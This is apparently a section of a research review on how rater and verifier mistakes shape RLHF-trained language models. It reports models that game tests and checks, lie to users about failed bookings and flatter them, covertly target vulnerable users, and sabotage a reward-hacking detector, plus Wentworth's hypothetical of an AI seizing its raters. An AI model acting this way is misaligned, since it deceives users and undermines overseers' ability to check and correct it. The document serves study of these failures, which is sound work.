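A policy can also learn to exploit a rater mistake only with the raters who make it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In therapy-like conversations, some users wanted encouragement for harmful behavior, such as drug use, and approved when they got it, so the model learned to encourage them. Even when only 2% of users approved of such encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from the conversation and behaved properly with everyone else.

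A developer looking at averages would have had trouble noticing this. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. In a separate booking task, where users couldn't see that a reservation had failed, the model learned to say it had succeeded. When the researchers used another AI model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the trained model stopped lying but began steering users away from booking.

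Williams and colleagues simulated these users and acknowledge that some of the reactions were unrealistic. Wen and colleagues provide more direct evidence about people, since their human evaluators approved more wrong answers after RLHF. Williams and colleagues also expect paid raters to be harder to target individually than users. A model usually has no information about the person who will judge its response, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. The main exception is when raters write the conversations themselves, as they did for Anthropic's helpfulness data.

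But a policy always receives the request, even when it has no information about the rater. If careful raters judge 98% of topics reliably but tend to accept the same kind of false answer on the other 2%, a policy could learn to give false answers only on those topics.

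## Using a small set of very carefully checked labels

Developers can't spend hours checking every label, and a long training run produces far more responses than people could read. A more practical plan is to check a small sample very carefully and use the results to correct the rest. In one version, the 10,000-label proposal, a reward model learns only from the careful labels. Developers could also use careful labels to correct a larger set of hurried ones, or to find undeserved rewards while a policy trains.

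### What the training record can't reveal

A developer might hope to find undeserved rewards without extra checks, by looking for suspicious patterns in the training data. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that no such method can work in every case. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, means training a policy on rewards from a verifier.)

Suppose a fixed verifier gives each response 1 or 0 and never rejects a correct one. It rewards two groups of responses, A and B, but only one group is correct. The verifier gives the same rewards whichever group that is, so a policy that starts from the same point and trains with the same random choices gets exactly the same updates in both cases. A monitor that uses only the prompts, responses and rewards must also give the same verdict in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one. For the same reason,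 no adjustment based only on this record can guarantee fewer wrong responses without risking a loss of correct ones.

More rewards from the same verifier don't help. A penalty for drifting from the starting model doesn't help either, because it limits how far the policy moves but doesn't keep it from moving toward errors.

However, the proof leaves out what people know about the task itself. Someone who knows arithmetic can reject "2 + 2 = 5" regardless of the reward it earned. So some monitors may succeed, but only with information about correctness from outside the training record.

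The paper also shows that it matters how common errors are when training starts. In its simplest example, a policy chooses between a correct response, a wrong response that earns the same reward, and a response that earns nothing. If c and w are the probabilities of the correct response and the rewarded wrong one, the log odds of wrong against correct change at the rate

(1 − c − w) × (w − c)

Training favors whichever rewarded response is already more common, although the formula for the ideal policy would leave the odds between them unchanged. In slightly richer simulations, accuracy kept rising when 10% of rewarded responses were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell throughout when half were wrong. This is some reason to make errors rare before training, even if a few remain.

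### Audits during training

Moya and colleagues propose correcting the policy with audits, in which someone checks whether a rewarded response was really correct. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The policy writes responses, the verifier rewards some of them, and the training algorithm calculates its usual update.
2. Auditors check a random share of the rewarded responses.
3. The algorithm uses the wrong ones to estimate which changes to the policy would make undeserved rewards more common. If auditors check a quarter of the rewarded responses, each error they find counts four times.
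4. The algorithm removes any part of this estimate that would change the total reward, then pushes the policy in the opposite direction.

The researchers tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, following a rule in the prompt. The verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt included a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint got a reward. The researchers first trained the model on a mix of correct answers, copied hints and answers that would get no reward. The table gives averages over five training runs of 320 responses each, measured on new prompts.

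| Training | Correct responses | Wrong responses that earn a reward | Audits per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.5% | 39.1% | – |
| No audits | 2.2% | 97.2% | 0 |
| A quarter of rewarded responses audited | 95.2% | 4.4% | 72 |
| All rewarded responses audited | 97.2% | 1.7% | 293 |

About 72 audits were enough to turn a nearly total failure into a success. A simpler version pushed against the whole estimate without first removing the part that would change the total reward. It took longer but did just as well by the end (96.1% correct with a quarter audited).

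The task was unusually favorable to auditing. At the start, more than half of the rewarded responses copied hints, so random audits found many of them. If only 1% of rewarded responses had been wrong, 72 audits would have had about an even chance of finding even one. The audits were also always right, which human audits of difficult work would not be.

The timing of the audits also matters, because the formal guarantee requires them to cover every kind of rewarded error that the policy produces throughout training. In a simulation where the audits covered a fixed set of responses, errors remained common if the set included only a small share of them. Labels that people perfected before training have the same weakness if the policy later produces new kinds of rewarded error.

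### Alternating a faulty check with a correct one

Egashira and colleagues tried a cruder remedy in their arithmetic experiments, using the faulty verifier for most training steps and a perfect one for the rest.

Using the perfect verifier at one step in ten mostly fixed the plateaus, in which the model had stalled below its potential. The model kept improving, though more slowly than with perfect rewards. However, occasional use of the perfect verifier only delayed collapse a little, and preventing it required using the verifier at every other step.

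Even at the lower rate of one step in ten, a run of 500 steps with 256 responses each requires 12,800 perfect judgments, somewhat more than the 10,000 careful labels in the original proposal. At one step in two, the same run requires 64,000 perfect judgments.

In most cases, the unwanted habit also survived. The model learned to combine the trigger with correct arithmetic, so nearly every response earned a reward from the faulty verifier. Training steps with that verifier then taught the model almost nothing, and it improved only through steps with the perfect verifier. The perfect verifier checked only the answer, so it did not penalize the trigger. A developer who measured accuracy would think the problem was mostly solved, but the model would still have a habit learned from mistaken rewards.

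### Correcting many labels with a few

Careful labels can also help before reinforcement learning begins, by showing how often the other labels are wrong. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the careful labels to train a better reward model. The method works with labels that mark a single response as good or bad, like a thumbs-up button, not with comparisons.

For each response, the method estimates m, the chance that a good response like it gets marked bad, and f, the chance that a bad one gets marked good. It then replaces the label (1 for good, 0 for bad) with

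(label − f) / (1 − m − f)

Suppose m is 10% and f is 30%. A "good" label becomes about 1.17 and a "bad" label becomes −0.5. A response that is actually bad gets the first value 30% of the time and the second 70% of the time, so it averages 0. A response that is actually good averages 1. Single labels are still unreliable, but their errors cancel out on average.

The noisy labels alone generally aren't enough to determine m and f, so the method also needs the careful ones. A small neural network estimates the two rates for each response. Training adjusts these estimates until the corrected labels resemble the careful labels on responses with similar content. The reward model then trains on all the noisy labels with a loss that applies the same correction.

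Pan and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets. They kept 5% of the labels as they were and flipped some of the rest, with a probability that varied from one response to another. The table shows R², the share of the variation in unflipped test labels that each reward model's scores explained. A negative value means the scores predicted the labels less accurately than giving every response the same average score.

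| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| One error rate for all responses | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Best of the rival methods | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Most of the improvement over training without correction came from estimating a separate error rate for each response. The better reward models also produced safer policies. On HarmBench, a test of whether models resist harmful requests, a version of Qwen3 scored 0.79 after training with CleanRM and 0.67 after training without correction. In a test on UltraFeedback, adding carefully checked labels stopped helping once they covered about 3% of the data.

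These results show that a few good labels can make up for many bad ones when the errors depend on the response. But the researchers generated the errors by flipping labels according to another reward model's predictions, so they didn't test the biases of real raters. The "clean" labels were the original ones, so any mistakes in them counted as correct.

The correction also assumes that m + f is less than 1, which means raters must approve good responses of a given kind more often than bad ones. If they approve a persuasive falsehood 70% of the time and the less persuasive truth 20% of the time, m + f is 1.5 and the assumption fails. Approving persuasive falsehoods is among the mistakes that careful labeling most needs to fix.

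### How many checks certify a low error rate?

A developer can also use careful checks to estimate how many mistakes remain. Suppose that a share p of labels are wrong and a perfect checker examines n of them at random. The chance of finding no mistakes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

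If a checker finds no mistakes in 300 labels, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than 0.1% are wrong takes about 3,000 checks if the checker finds no mistakes, or about 4,700 if the checker finds one.

The labels' error rate has to be well below 0.1% for them to pass this test reliably. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, a sample of 3,000 has a 5% chance of containing no mistakes, compared with 74% if 0.01% are wrong.

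An imperfect checker weakens the result. If the checker misses half of all mistakes, the bound doubles to 6/n. If the checker shares the raters' false belief about some subject, finding no mistakes is no evidence that the labels on that subject are correct.

The bound is also an average over the kinds of questions in the sample. Suppose one kind makes up 0.1% of them and raters get every one wrong. The overall error rate is only 0.1%, and 3,000 random checks will include about three questions of that kind. A checker would need 300 to show that raters err on less than 1% of them, which would take about 300,000 random draws. Searching for such questions deliberately takes much less work, but the developer has to suspect the problem first.

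If training then makes the policy produce that kind of response 100 times as often, the error rate rises from 0.1% to 10%, and the earlier certificate no longer applies. A developer can fix this by drawing a new sample from the current policy. A new sample doesn't help with mistakes the checkers can't see, though, and Bowkis and colleagues expect optimization to concentrate errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them.

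### Debates that tolerate some wrong answers

If some human mistakes remain, a training method could be built to withstand them. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a form of debate between AI models that does this. Irving works on AI alignment at the UK's AI Security Institute.

One model, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and another, Bob, argues that it is false. The claim is too large for people to judge directly, so they answer only the smaller questions that come up in the argument. The proposal assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε (epsilon) of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones.

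Bob is therefore allowed to choose any set of questions that makes up no more than ε of the total, and to replace the human answer with whatever he likes whenever the debate reaches one of them. The questions that people get wrong are one of the sets Bob could choose. So if Alice can win whatever Bob chooses, her argument doesn't depend on people having answered those questions correctly. In theory, if the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on any ε of the questions.

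This standard can be very demanding. With 10,000 equally common questions and an ε of 1%, Bob can overwrite 100 answers. If each line of evidence for Alice's claim rests on a single answer, she needs at least 101 separate lines of evidence.

In a comment on the post, Wei Dai gave a more extreme example. Suppose the human is replaced by an oracle that knows whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one particular program. Bob could overwrite every answer relevant to that program, because those answers are a tiny fraction of the answers about all possible programs. Alice would then have a very hard time winning unless she could prove the answer without the oracle.

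The meaning of ε also depends on which questions count. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally encounter from those that trained debaters steer toward. Even if people are wrong about only 1% of ordinary questions, skilled debaters might steer them almost entirely to questions from that 1%. A developer can observe which questions come up in debates, but may not know how common they are in ordinary life. For either set of questions, the claim that people answer nearly all of them correctly remains an assumption.

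Dai asked how anyone could verify that assumption by experiment, since many of the questions that matter have no known answers to compare with. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time can answer some questions more accurately, which helps to estimate ε if the developer knows which questions to sample. Alternatively, developers could raise ε until the AI stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. Irving conceded that this "isn't amazing". It sets ε by how high it can go while the AI still makes useful progress, not by how often people are wrong.

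The first reply amounts to careful labeling of a sample, and it has the same limit, because a team that shares a bias will underestimate ε. In another comment, Irving noted that systematic human bias can make the underlying reasoning unsafe even before anyone considers how to train the debaters, and gave people's optimism about new safety schemes as an example.

### From easy cases to hard ones

Careful labels are most reliable on cases that people can judge, so their value depends on whether a model trained on those cases also behaves well on harder ones.

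In OpenAI's 2023 experiments on a related problem, strong models outperformed the weaker models that had labeled their training data, but still copied many of the weaker models' mistakes. In one setting, the weak model was wrong on about 40% of the questions. The strong model repeated about 70% of those errors, or 28% of all questions, and made new mistakes on only about 6%. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that models trained on weak labels generally do worse than models trained on correct ones, and that the main difficulty is finding out which weak labels are right.

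Early results on easy training data were encouraging. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* found that models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. Another 2024 study found that reward models could generalize from easy problems to hard ones even when models trained to imitate easy solutions didn't.

Later studies found less transfer. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used results from thousands of language models to sort the questions in each of six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty. They then trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on levels close to the training level. The benefit shrank as the gap grew, and accuracy sometimes fell below what it was before training. *Rethinking RL Evaluation*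 (2025) found a similar limit in reinforcement learning, where models trained on easier problems didn't improve in the same way on harder ones.

Kordi and colleagues measured how hard questions are for models, which had little to do with how hard they are for people. Questions that people can label with confidence may therefore include some that are hard for models, and so cover a wider range of difficulty than the easiest level in this study. The study also didn't test reward models, for which the earlier results were more encouraging.

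Another approach uses no human labels and looks for answers that a pretrained model finds consistent with one another. This can work better than using bad labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) found that human labels failed to bring out a model's full ability in a gender-prediction task where models are much better than people. The labels were only 60% accurate on the test questions. But the label-free method did no better than guessing when tested on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun, because a model can't infer an unusual preference without information about it.

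In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches under harder conditions. For the easy-to-hard method, they trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal activity, using correct labels for statements about which of two numbers is larger. They then gave it pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems and used it to pick the correct one. In some tests, the prompt also said that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random.

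This irrelevant remark lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. When the researchers asked whether politicians' statements were true, most methods gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than they matched whether the statements were true. Combining the two approaches helped only in some cases.

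The experiments used fairly small open models and didn't include fine-tuning, so other methods may do better. But they show how correct labels can leave out the cases that matter. Statements about which number is larger don't train a classifier to ignore somebody's opinion, because they contain no opinions. Canavan and colleagues add that developers would most want these methods where they have no correct labels to test against, so a failure there could go unnoticed until it caused serious harm.

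## Whether rewarded mistakes become goals, and what correct labels leave open

Some undeserved rewards will get past any practical amount of checking. A policy learns something from them, but not necessarily a goal. Suppose raters reward a coding assistant for reporting that all tests passed when it never ran them. The table shows three things the assistant could learn.

| What it learns | How it then behaves | What would show this |
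|---|---|---|
| A local habit | It makes the false report on coding tasks like those in training. | The false reports stop when researchers change the type of task or the prompt. |
| A broad tendency | It is also less honest elsewhere, such as about documents it hasn't read. | Dishonesty rises on tasks unrelated to the training. |
| A goal of winning approval | It does whatever works. It rewrites the tests if a reviewer will rerun them, and reports honestly to a reviewer who checks everything. | When researchers block one route to approval, the model finds another. |

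A goal is the hardest of these to detect, because a model that seeks approval will behave well whenever it expects a careful check.

Some rewarded tricks stay tied to the conditions in which they were rewarded. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained two Qwen models on arithmetic puzzles that they could cheat on by changing the code that checked their answers. During training, the prompt included an extra line about the loophole, and the models cheated nearly 100% of the time. When tested without that line, they almost never cheated.

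How far a learned habit spreads also depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes experiments with about 750 coding problems and 26 ways to cheat on them. After fine-tuning on some of the tricks, models in OpenAI's GPT-OSS family readily began cheating in other ways. Qwen 3 models got much better at tricks they hadn't been trained on only when the prompt explicitly asked them to cheat.

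### Why training might favor a goal of high ratings

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Wentworth argues that raters' mistakes push an AI toward pursuing ratings for their own sake, and Tyre questions the argument.

Wentworth distinguishes what an AI understands from what its plans aim at. A capable AI would probably form a concept close to the human idea of happiness without labels. It would also form a concept of how its raters decide. Training could make its plans aim at either one. Both kinds of plan earn the same reward when the raters' verdicts match people's real happiness, but plans that aim at the verdict earn more when the two differ.

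As a crude model, suppose that each training step multiplies the odds that an AI pursues ratings rather than real value by e^d, where d is the average difference in reward between the two. If pursuing ratings earns one extra point in 10% of cases, d is 0.1 and the odds grow about 22,000-fold in 100 steps. If careful labeling reduces those cases to 0.1%, the odds grow by only about 11% in 100 steps, but they still grow 22,000-fold in 10,000 steps. In this model, careful labeling makes the shift toward pursuing ratings 100 times slower but doesn't stop it. Real training has many other influences, and some could easily outweigh such a small difference in reward.

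Wentworth describes a danger that comes after training, when a more powerful AI can raise its ratings in new ways. If its goal is a high rating from what a person would say about a few snapshots of the world, it could perfect the snapshots and neglect everything else. An AI that wants high ratings from its actual raters could lock them in mechanical suits that make them press the thumbs-up button.

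Tyre objects that raters would strongly condemn such behavior if it came up in a simulation during training. Wentworth replies that an AI with an accurate picture of its training would know that the people in the simulation weren't giving the ratings. It would leave them alone because the real raters were watching. Outside the simulation, the same reasoning would lead it to seize the real raters. The AI wouldn't need to have planned any deception during training.

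Tyre also objects that, early in training, an AI may not understand its raters well enough to aim at their verdicts. It could more easily learn simple motives, such as not hurting people. By the time it understands the raters, it may already have such motives and try to keep them from changing.

This hope depends on the AI generalizing by the right amount, as Tyre acknowledges. An AI that learns not to stab or shoot people must also conclude that it shouldn't freeze them. But it must not generalize so far that it adopts the rule that best explains all of its training, which is to do whatever the raters reward.

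Wentworth expects simple urges to matter less in a more general AI, which would rely more on planning. Tyre points out that GPT-4 is fairly general but seems closer to a collection of overlapping rules of thumb. Tyre eventually accepts Wentworth's argument, tentatively, as a good guess about very capable AI, but expects real systems to be surprising.

Neither offers experimental evidence. Tyre's point about timing also seems weaker for language models, which are trained on text about raters and rewards before reinforcement learning begins. But that text also covers honesty and kindness, so simple good motives could have a head start too.

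### Reward as a cause of habits

Alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward is not usually what a trained model ends up pursuing. In common training methods, reward changes a model's parameters so that whatever computation led to the reward becomes more likely in similar situations. Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button to reward it each time it puts trash in a can. The presses strengthen its ability to recognize trash, pick it up and carry it to the can. If the robot later discovers the button, it has no particular reason to press it, because doing so would only train it to press the button more and put away less trash.

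Turner also denies that selecting for reward must produce a model that wants reward. Turner and Yudkowsky both cite evolution as a process that failed to produce the goal it selected for, since most people don't try to have as many children as possible. Their arguments are compatible, because a model that doesn't pursue reward may not pursue what its designers wanted either.

Other researchers dispute how widely Turner's argument applies. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online question, cites the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner's essay was about methods that directly adjust a policy, as RLHF usually does, and not systems that explicitly search for the actions with the highest predicted reward.

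By 2025, Turner thought reward-seeking was more likely than the original essay had suggested, partly because language models already know what reward is when reinforcement learning begins. If a model sometimes reasons about how to get reward, training can strengthen that reasoning. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a model that reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both. In an Anthropic experiment that gradually encouraged models to tamper with their own reward, the models did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials.

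A model could avoid tampering and still aim to impress its raters, so these results don't settle the dispute between Tyre and Wentworth. But Turner's account implies that the same labeling mistake can reinforce different behaviors. Two models might make the same false claim, one because it lacks the relevant knowledge and the other because it has worked out that raters will believe it. Rewarding the first would reinforce a factual error, while rewarding the second would reinforce looking for claims that raters can't check. Raters who see only the final answers would give both the same label.

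### When bad examples change unrelated behavior

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which the researchers called emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They tested the models with 44 prompts on other subjects. When they asked a model trained on incorrect car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

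These models had learned by imitating written answers. The researchers tested whether rewards alone could have the same effect by training o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. The model also became broadly misaligned, even though the grader gave it only a score for each answer. The effect was stronger in a version without safety training. In some of their written reasoning, the models referred to playing a different character, such as a "bad boy persona".

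Wang and colleagues then looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the models trained on bad answers. They suggest that a language model learns many characters from its training text. In their account, making a malicious character more prominent is an easy way to produce bad answers in one field, but it also changes how the model behaves in others.

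Later work supports parts of this explanation. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They also searched a million web documents for text that activated the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

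The effect is also uneven. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before the narrow training to predict how well it would behave on particular questions afterward. The type of misbehavior also varies with the training data. Models trained on insecure code more often talk about gaining control or violating privacy, while models trained on bad advice more often give harmful recommendations. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says that researchers still disagree about why the effect spreads so widely, partly because they have tested competing explanations on different models and data.

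If the explanation based on characters is right, some labeling mistakes are more dangerous than others. Many honest, helpful characters could write an answer that is slightly too long. Far fewer would tell a patient to ignore a serious symptom, so rewarding that answer might change a model's character more.

### How many bad examples it takes

Wang and colleagues also mixed good and bad examples, keeping the total at 6,000. Subtly wrong health advice caused mild misalignment when it made up 25% of the examples, and insecure code did so only at 75%. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, though the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. A developer who relied on that test alone would have missed this early sign of trouble.

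Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a similar experiment with code, finance, health and law. Their graphs show noticeable moral misalignment only when more than 75% of the examples were wrong, and none when the examples were code. The paper contradicts itself about smaller amounts, reporting in one place that making 10–25% of the examples wrong had insignificant effects and in another that it increased dangerous and misaligned outputs by an order of magnitude. This makes it weak evidence for any particular threshold.

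These percentages aren't directly comparable to raters' error rates. Raters may well get one comparison in six wrong, but a typical mistake rewards the slightly worse of two ordinary answers, and the bad examples in these experiments were far worse than that. However, Wang and colleagues caution that 25% is not a lower bound, because people who deliberately poison training data can change a model's behavior by corrupting a much smaller share of it.

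Careful labeling could keep bad examples well below these levels. Even the 5% mixture contained 300 bad examples out of 6,000, while labels that are 99.9% accurate would leave ten out of 10,000. The main risk is that a policy will find a rare mistake and make it common during training.

Emergent misalignment was also easy to reverse. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, about 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment score of a model trained on insecure code to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so some of that habit apparently remained after the broader misalignment had mostly gone.

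It was easy to reverse, which suggests that these models had not acquired a goal that they defended against change. But the tests mostly consisted of answering questions, which gave the models few chances to defend one.

### When learned cheating spreads

Reward hacking is closer to what happens when a verifier or rater makes a mistake, because the model itself finds the behavior that earns an undeserved reward. The most detailed study of how such behavior spreads is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic.

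They first taught a pretrained model about possible ways to cheat, either through extra documents or through the prompt. They then trained it on real coding environments that Anthropic had used to train its models and that were vulnerable to these tricks. One trick was to exit the program early with a code that signaled success, before any test could fail.

The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers asked it about its goals, its reasoning often described hiding harmful aims behind a safe answer. They also asked it to help code a detector for reward hacking, a task from their own research. In 12% of attempts, it tried to sabotage the code in a way that would have made the detector less effective.

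This sabotage is better evidence of a goal than a malicious answer to a survey question, because it required different actions from those that had earned rewards and would have helped hide cheating. But a model that had learned to act like a stereotypical villain might also have sabotaged the detector, even if it had no stable goal of getting rewards or anything else. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to test whether the model pursued the same outcome across many situations, including ones where doing so looked nothing like villainy.

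Ordinary safety training with human feedback made the model behave well in conversations like those used in the training, but misalignment persisted when the model worked as an agent. A developer who checked only conversations would have concluded that the training had worked.

Changing how the prompt described cheating did much more. In a method called inoculation prompting, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still learned to cheat, but the wider misalignment fell by 75–90%. So how far the misbehavior spread depended on whether the model had been told not to cheat, as well as on the number of undeserved rewards.

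This effect may be hard to achieve just by teaching a model that cheating is compatible with good character. In an experiment modeled on Anthropic's, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 documents arguing this, then trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. The documents did not stop reward hacking from causing emergent misalignment.

The spread can also be narrower than in the Anthropic study. Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real coding tasks, and it scored 0% on their main misalignment test but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training on cheating that caused minor harm raised the rate of successful cheating on tasks where it would cause serious harm from 28% to 78%. Training only on tasks without oversight raised the rate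 of cheating that required evading oversight from 23% to 50%. The tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, which probably helped the behavior carry over.

### A flattering version of ChatGPT

These experiments deliberately gave models many bad examples or easy ways to cheat. A less extreme case occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI released it on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

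In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It said user feedback can favor agreeable answers and had probably made the problem worse.

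Suppose, for example, that the main reward subtracts one point for a flattering answer and the user ratings add three. Flattery then increases the total reward once the user ratings have more than a quarter of the total weight. The larger, less careful user ratings can therefore outweigh the main reward even if it is prepared as carefully as before.

OpenAI's checks also disagreed. Its usual automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Careful human judgment picked up a problem that these cheaper and more numerous measurements missed, when some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

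Flattery appeared in many kinds of conversation, so it was at least a broad tendency. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model was pursuing approval as a goal. Establishing that would have required testing whether the model stopped flattering people who clearly disliked flattery, and whether it found other ways to please them.

Also, not all of these ratings were mistakes from the users' point of view. People who pressed thumbs-up may have accurately reported that they enjoyed an answer. The ratings became label errors only when OpenAI used them as evidence of an answer's quality.

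### Goals that fit every correct label

In the cases so far, the unintended behavior came from the rewards or examples. But even perfect labels can leave a model's goal undecided. Tyre asks whether the problem would disappear if raters knew everything. Wentworth replies that the pressure toward ratings would go away, but a model could still learn either the goal of making people happy or the goal of having them rated as happy. If the two always go together in training, the labels can't favor one over the other, and which one the model learns depends on other things, such as which is simpler.

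The result can be goal misgeneralization, in which a model remains capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. In a well-known example, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles. They rewarded the agent for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right end of the level.

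The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided obstacles skillfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Every reward in training had been correct, but getting the coin and getting to the end had earned the same rewards, so training did not favor the intended goal.

The failure became much less common when the researchers moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, where an agent that ran to the end without the coin missed its reward. More accurate checks of whether the agent had reached the coin would not have helped.

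Developers who label carefully could use the same approach by including cases that separate the intended goal from likely alternatives, such as true answers that sound hesitant and false ones that sound confident. They would have to think of the alternatives in advance. To separate "give true answers" from "give answers that careful checkers believe", they would need to construct cases that fool the checkers but have a known answer, such as a proof with a planted error that reviewers usually miss.

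### Correct answers from suspicious reasoning

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) showed with GPT-4o-mini that correct labels can also strengthen bad behavior directly. The model had to write short programs and could see some tests, one of which was wrong. A program could pass the wrong test only by including a special exception for it, which the researchers counted as a reward hack.

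They built the training data in three steps:

1. They told the model to pass all the tests, even if that required special exceptions. It then hacked in 28% of its responses.
2. They drew ten responses to each problem, used a language model to identify hacks, and kept only honest solutions.
3. They trained the model on these solutions with the instruction to hack removed.

This left 146 examples. The researchers read many of them, searched for suspicious words, and removed two or three hacks that the automatic judge had missed. As far as they could tell, every remaining answer was honest.

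The trained model nevertheless hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. The hacking rate fell when the researchers trained on honest solutions but left the instruction to hack in the prompt. Training with the instruction removed was nearly as harmful as ordinary training on a dataset made entirely of hacks. A commenter pointed out that this comparison somewhat overstates the effect, because the ordinary training kept the instruction in the prompt and so might have taught the model to hack mainly when told to.

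The likely cause is the reasoning the model wrote before its answers. In half of these passages the model mentioned the test cases, in 32% it stated an intention to pass the tests, and in 20% it recognized that one test was wrong. In one example, the model had to find the smallest of three numbers and noticed that a test expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. It considered adding an exception, then wrote a correct program. The approving label was correct, but training also made the reasoning about exceptions more likely.

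Many of the passages were less suspicious. When a reader asked for a random sample of ten, the researchers judged seven innocent, one borderline and two suspicious. Some readers found the result unsurprising, since training a model on responses to a prompt, with the prompt left out, is a known way to make it behave as if the prompt were still there. Unusually, this worked even after the researchers had removed every response in which the model followed the instruction to hack.

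The responses might also have carried a hidden trace of the instruction that only a closely related model could pick up. To test this, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same data. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot to begin with. But all of the models hacked more than they did after training on honest solutions with the instruction left in the prompt, so a hidden trace specific to GPT-4o-mini can't explain the whole effect. Several readers suggested testing the role of the reasoning more directly by training on the programs without it, and the researchers agreed that this would be useful.

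Azarbal and colleagues don't think this process explains the hacking seen in leading models today. Developers don't normally tell a model to cheat and then delete the instruction. The experiment is also small and covers one kind of task. But its result contradicts the assumption that a model can learn to cheat only if someone rewards cheating.

This result supports Turner's view that training strengthens the steps leading to a reward as well as the rewarded answer. The labels covered the programs but not the reasoning, so one could argue that they weren't perfect. Labeling the reasoning too might fix this case, but a model that loses reward for suspicious reasoning might learn to stop writing it down while still acting on it.

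Some of these changes don't require labels. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained models on documents that discussed reward hacking without showing examples of it, and this changed how often the models hacked. They used a very large amount of text, and a smaller amount might have less effect, although most of the change appeared within roughly the first 59 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Still, some of a model's tendencies can come from what it has read, however carefully people label its answers.

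### Teaching reasons as well as answers

If correct answers don't determine which goal a model learns, developers can try to teach the reasons behind those answers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) tested this with older Claude models, aiming to reduce misbehavior on a test that put the model in fictional ethical dilemmas.

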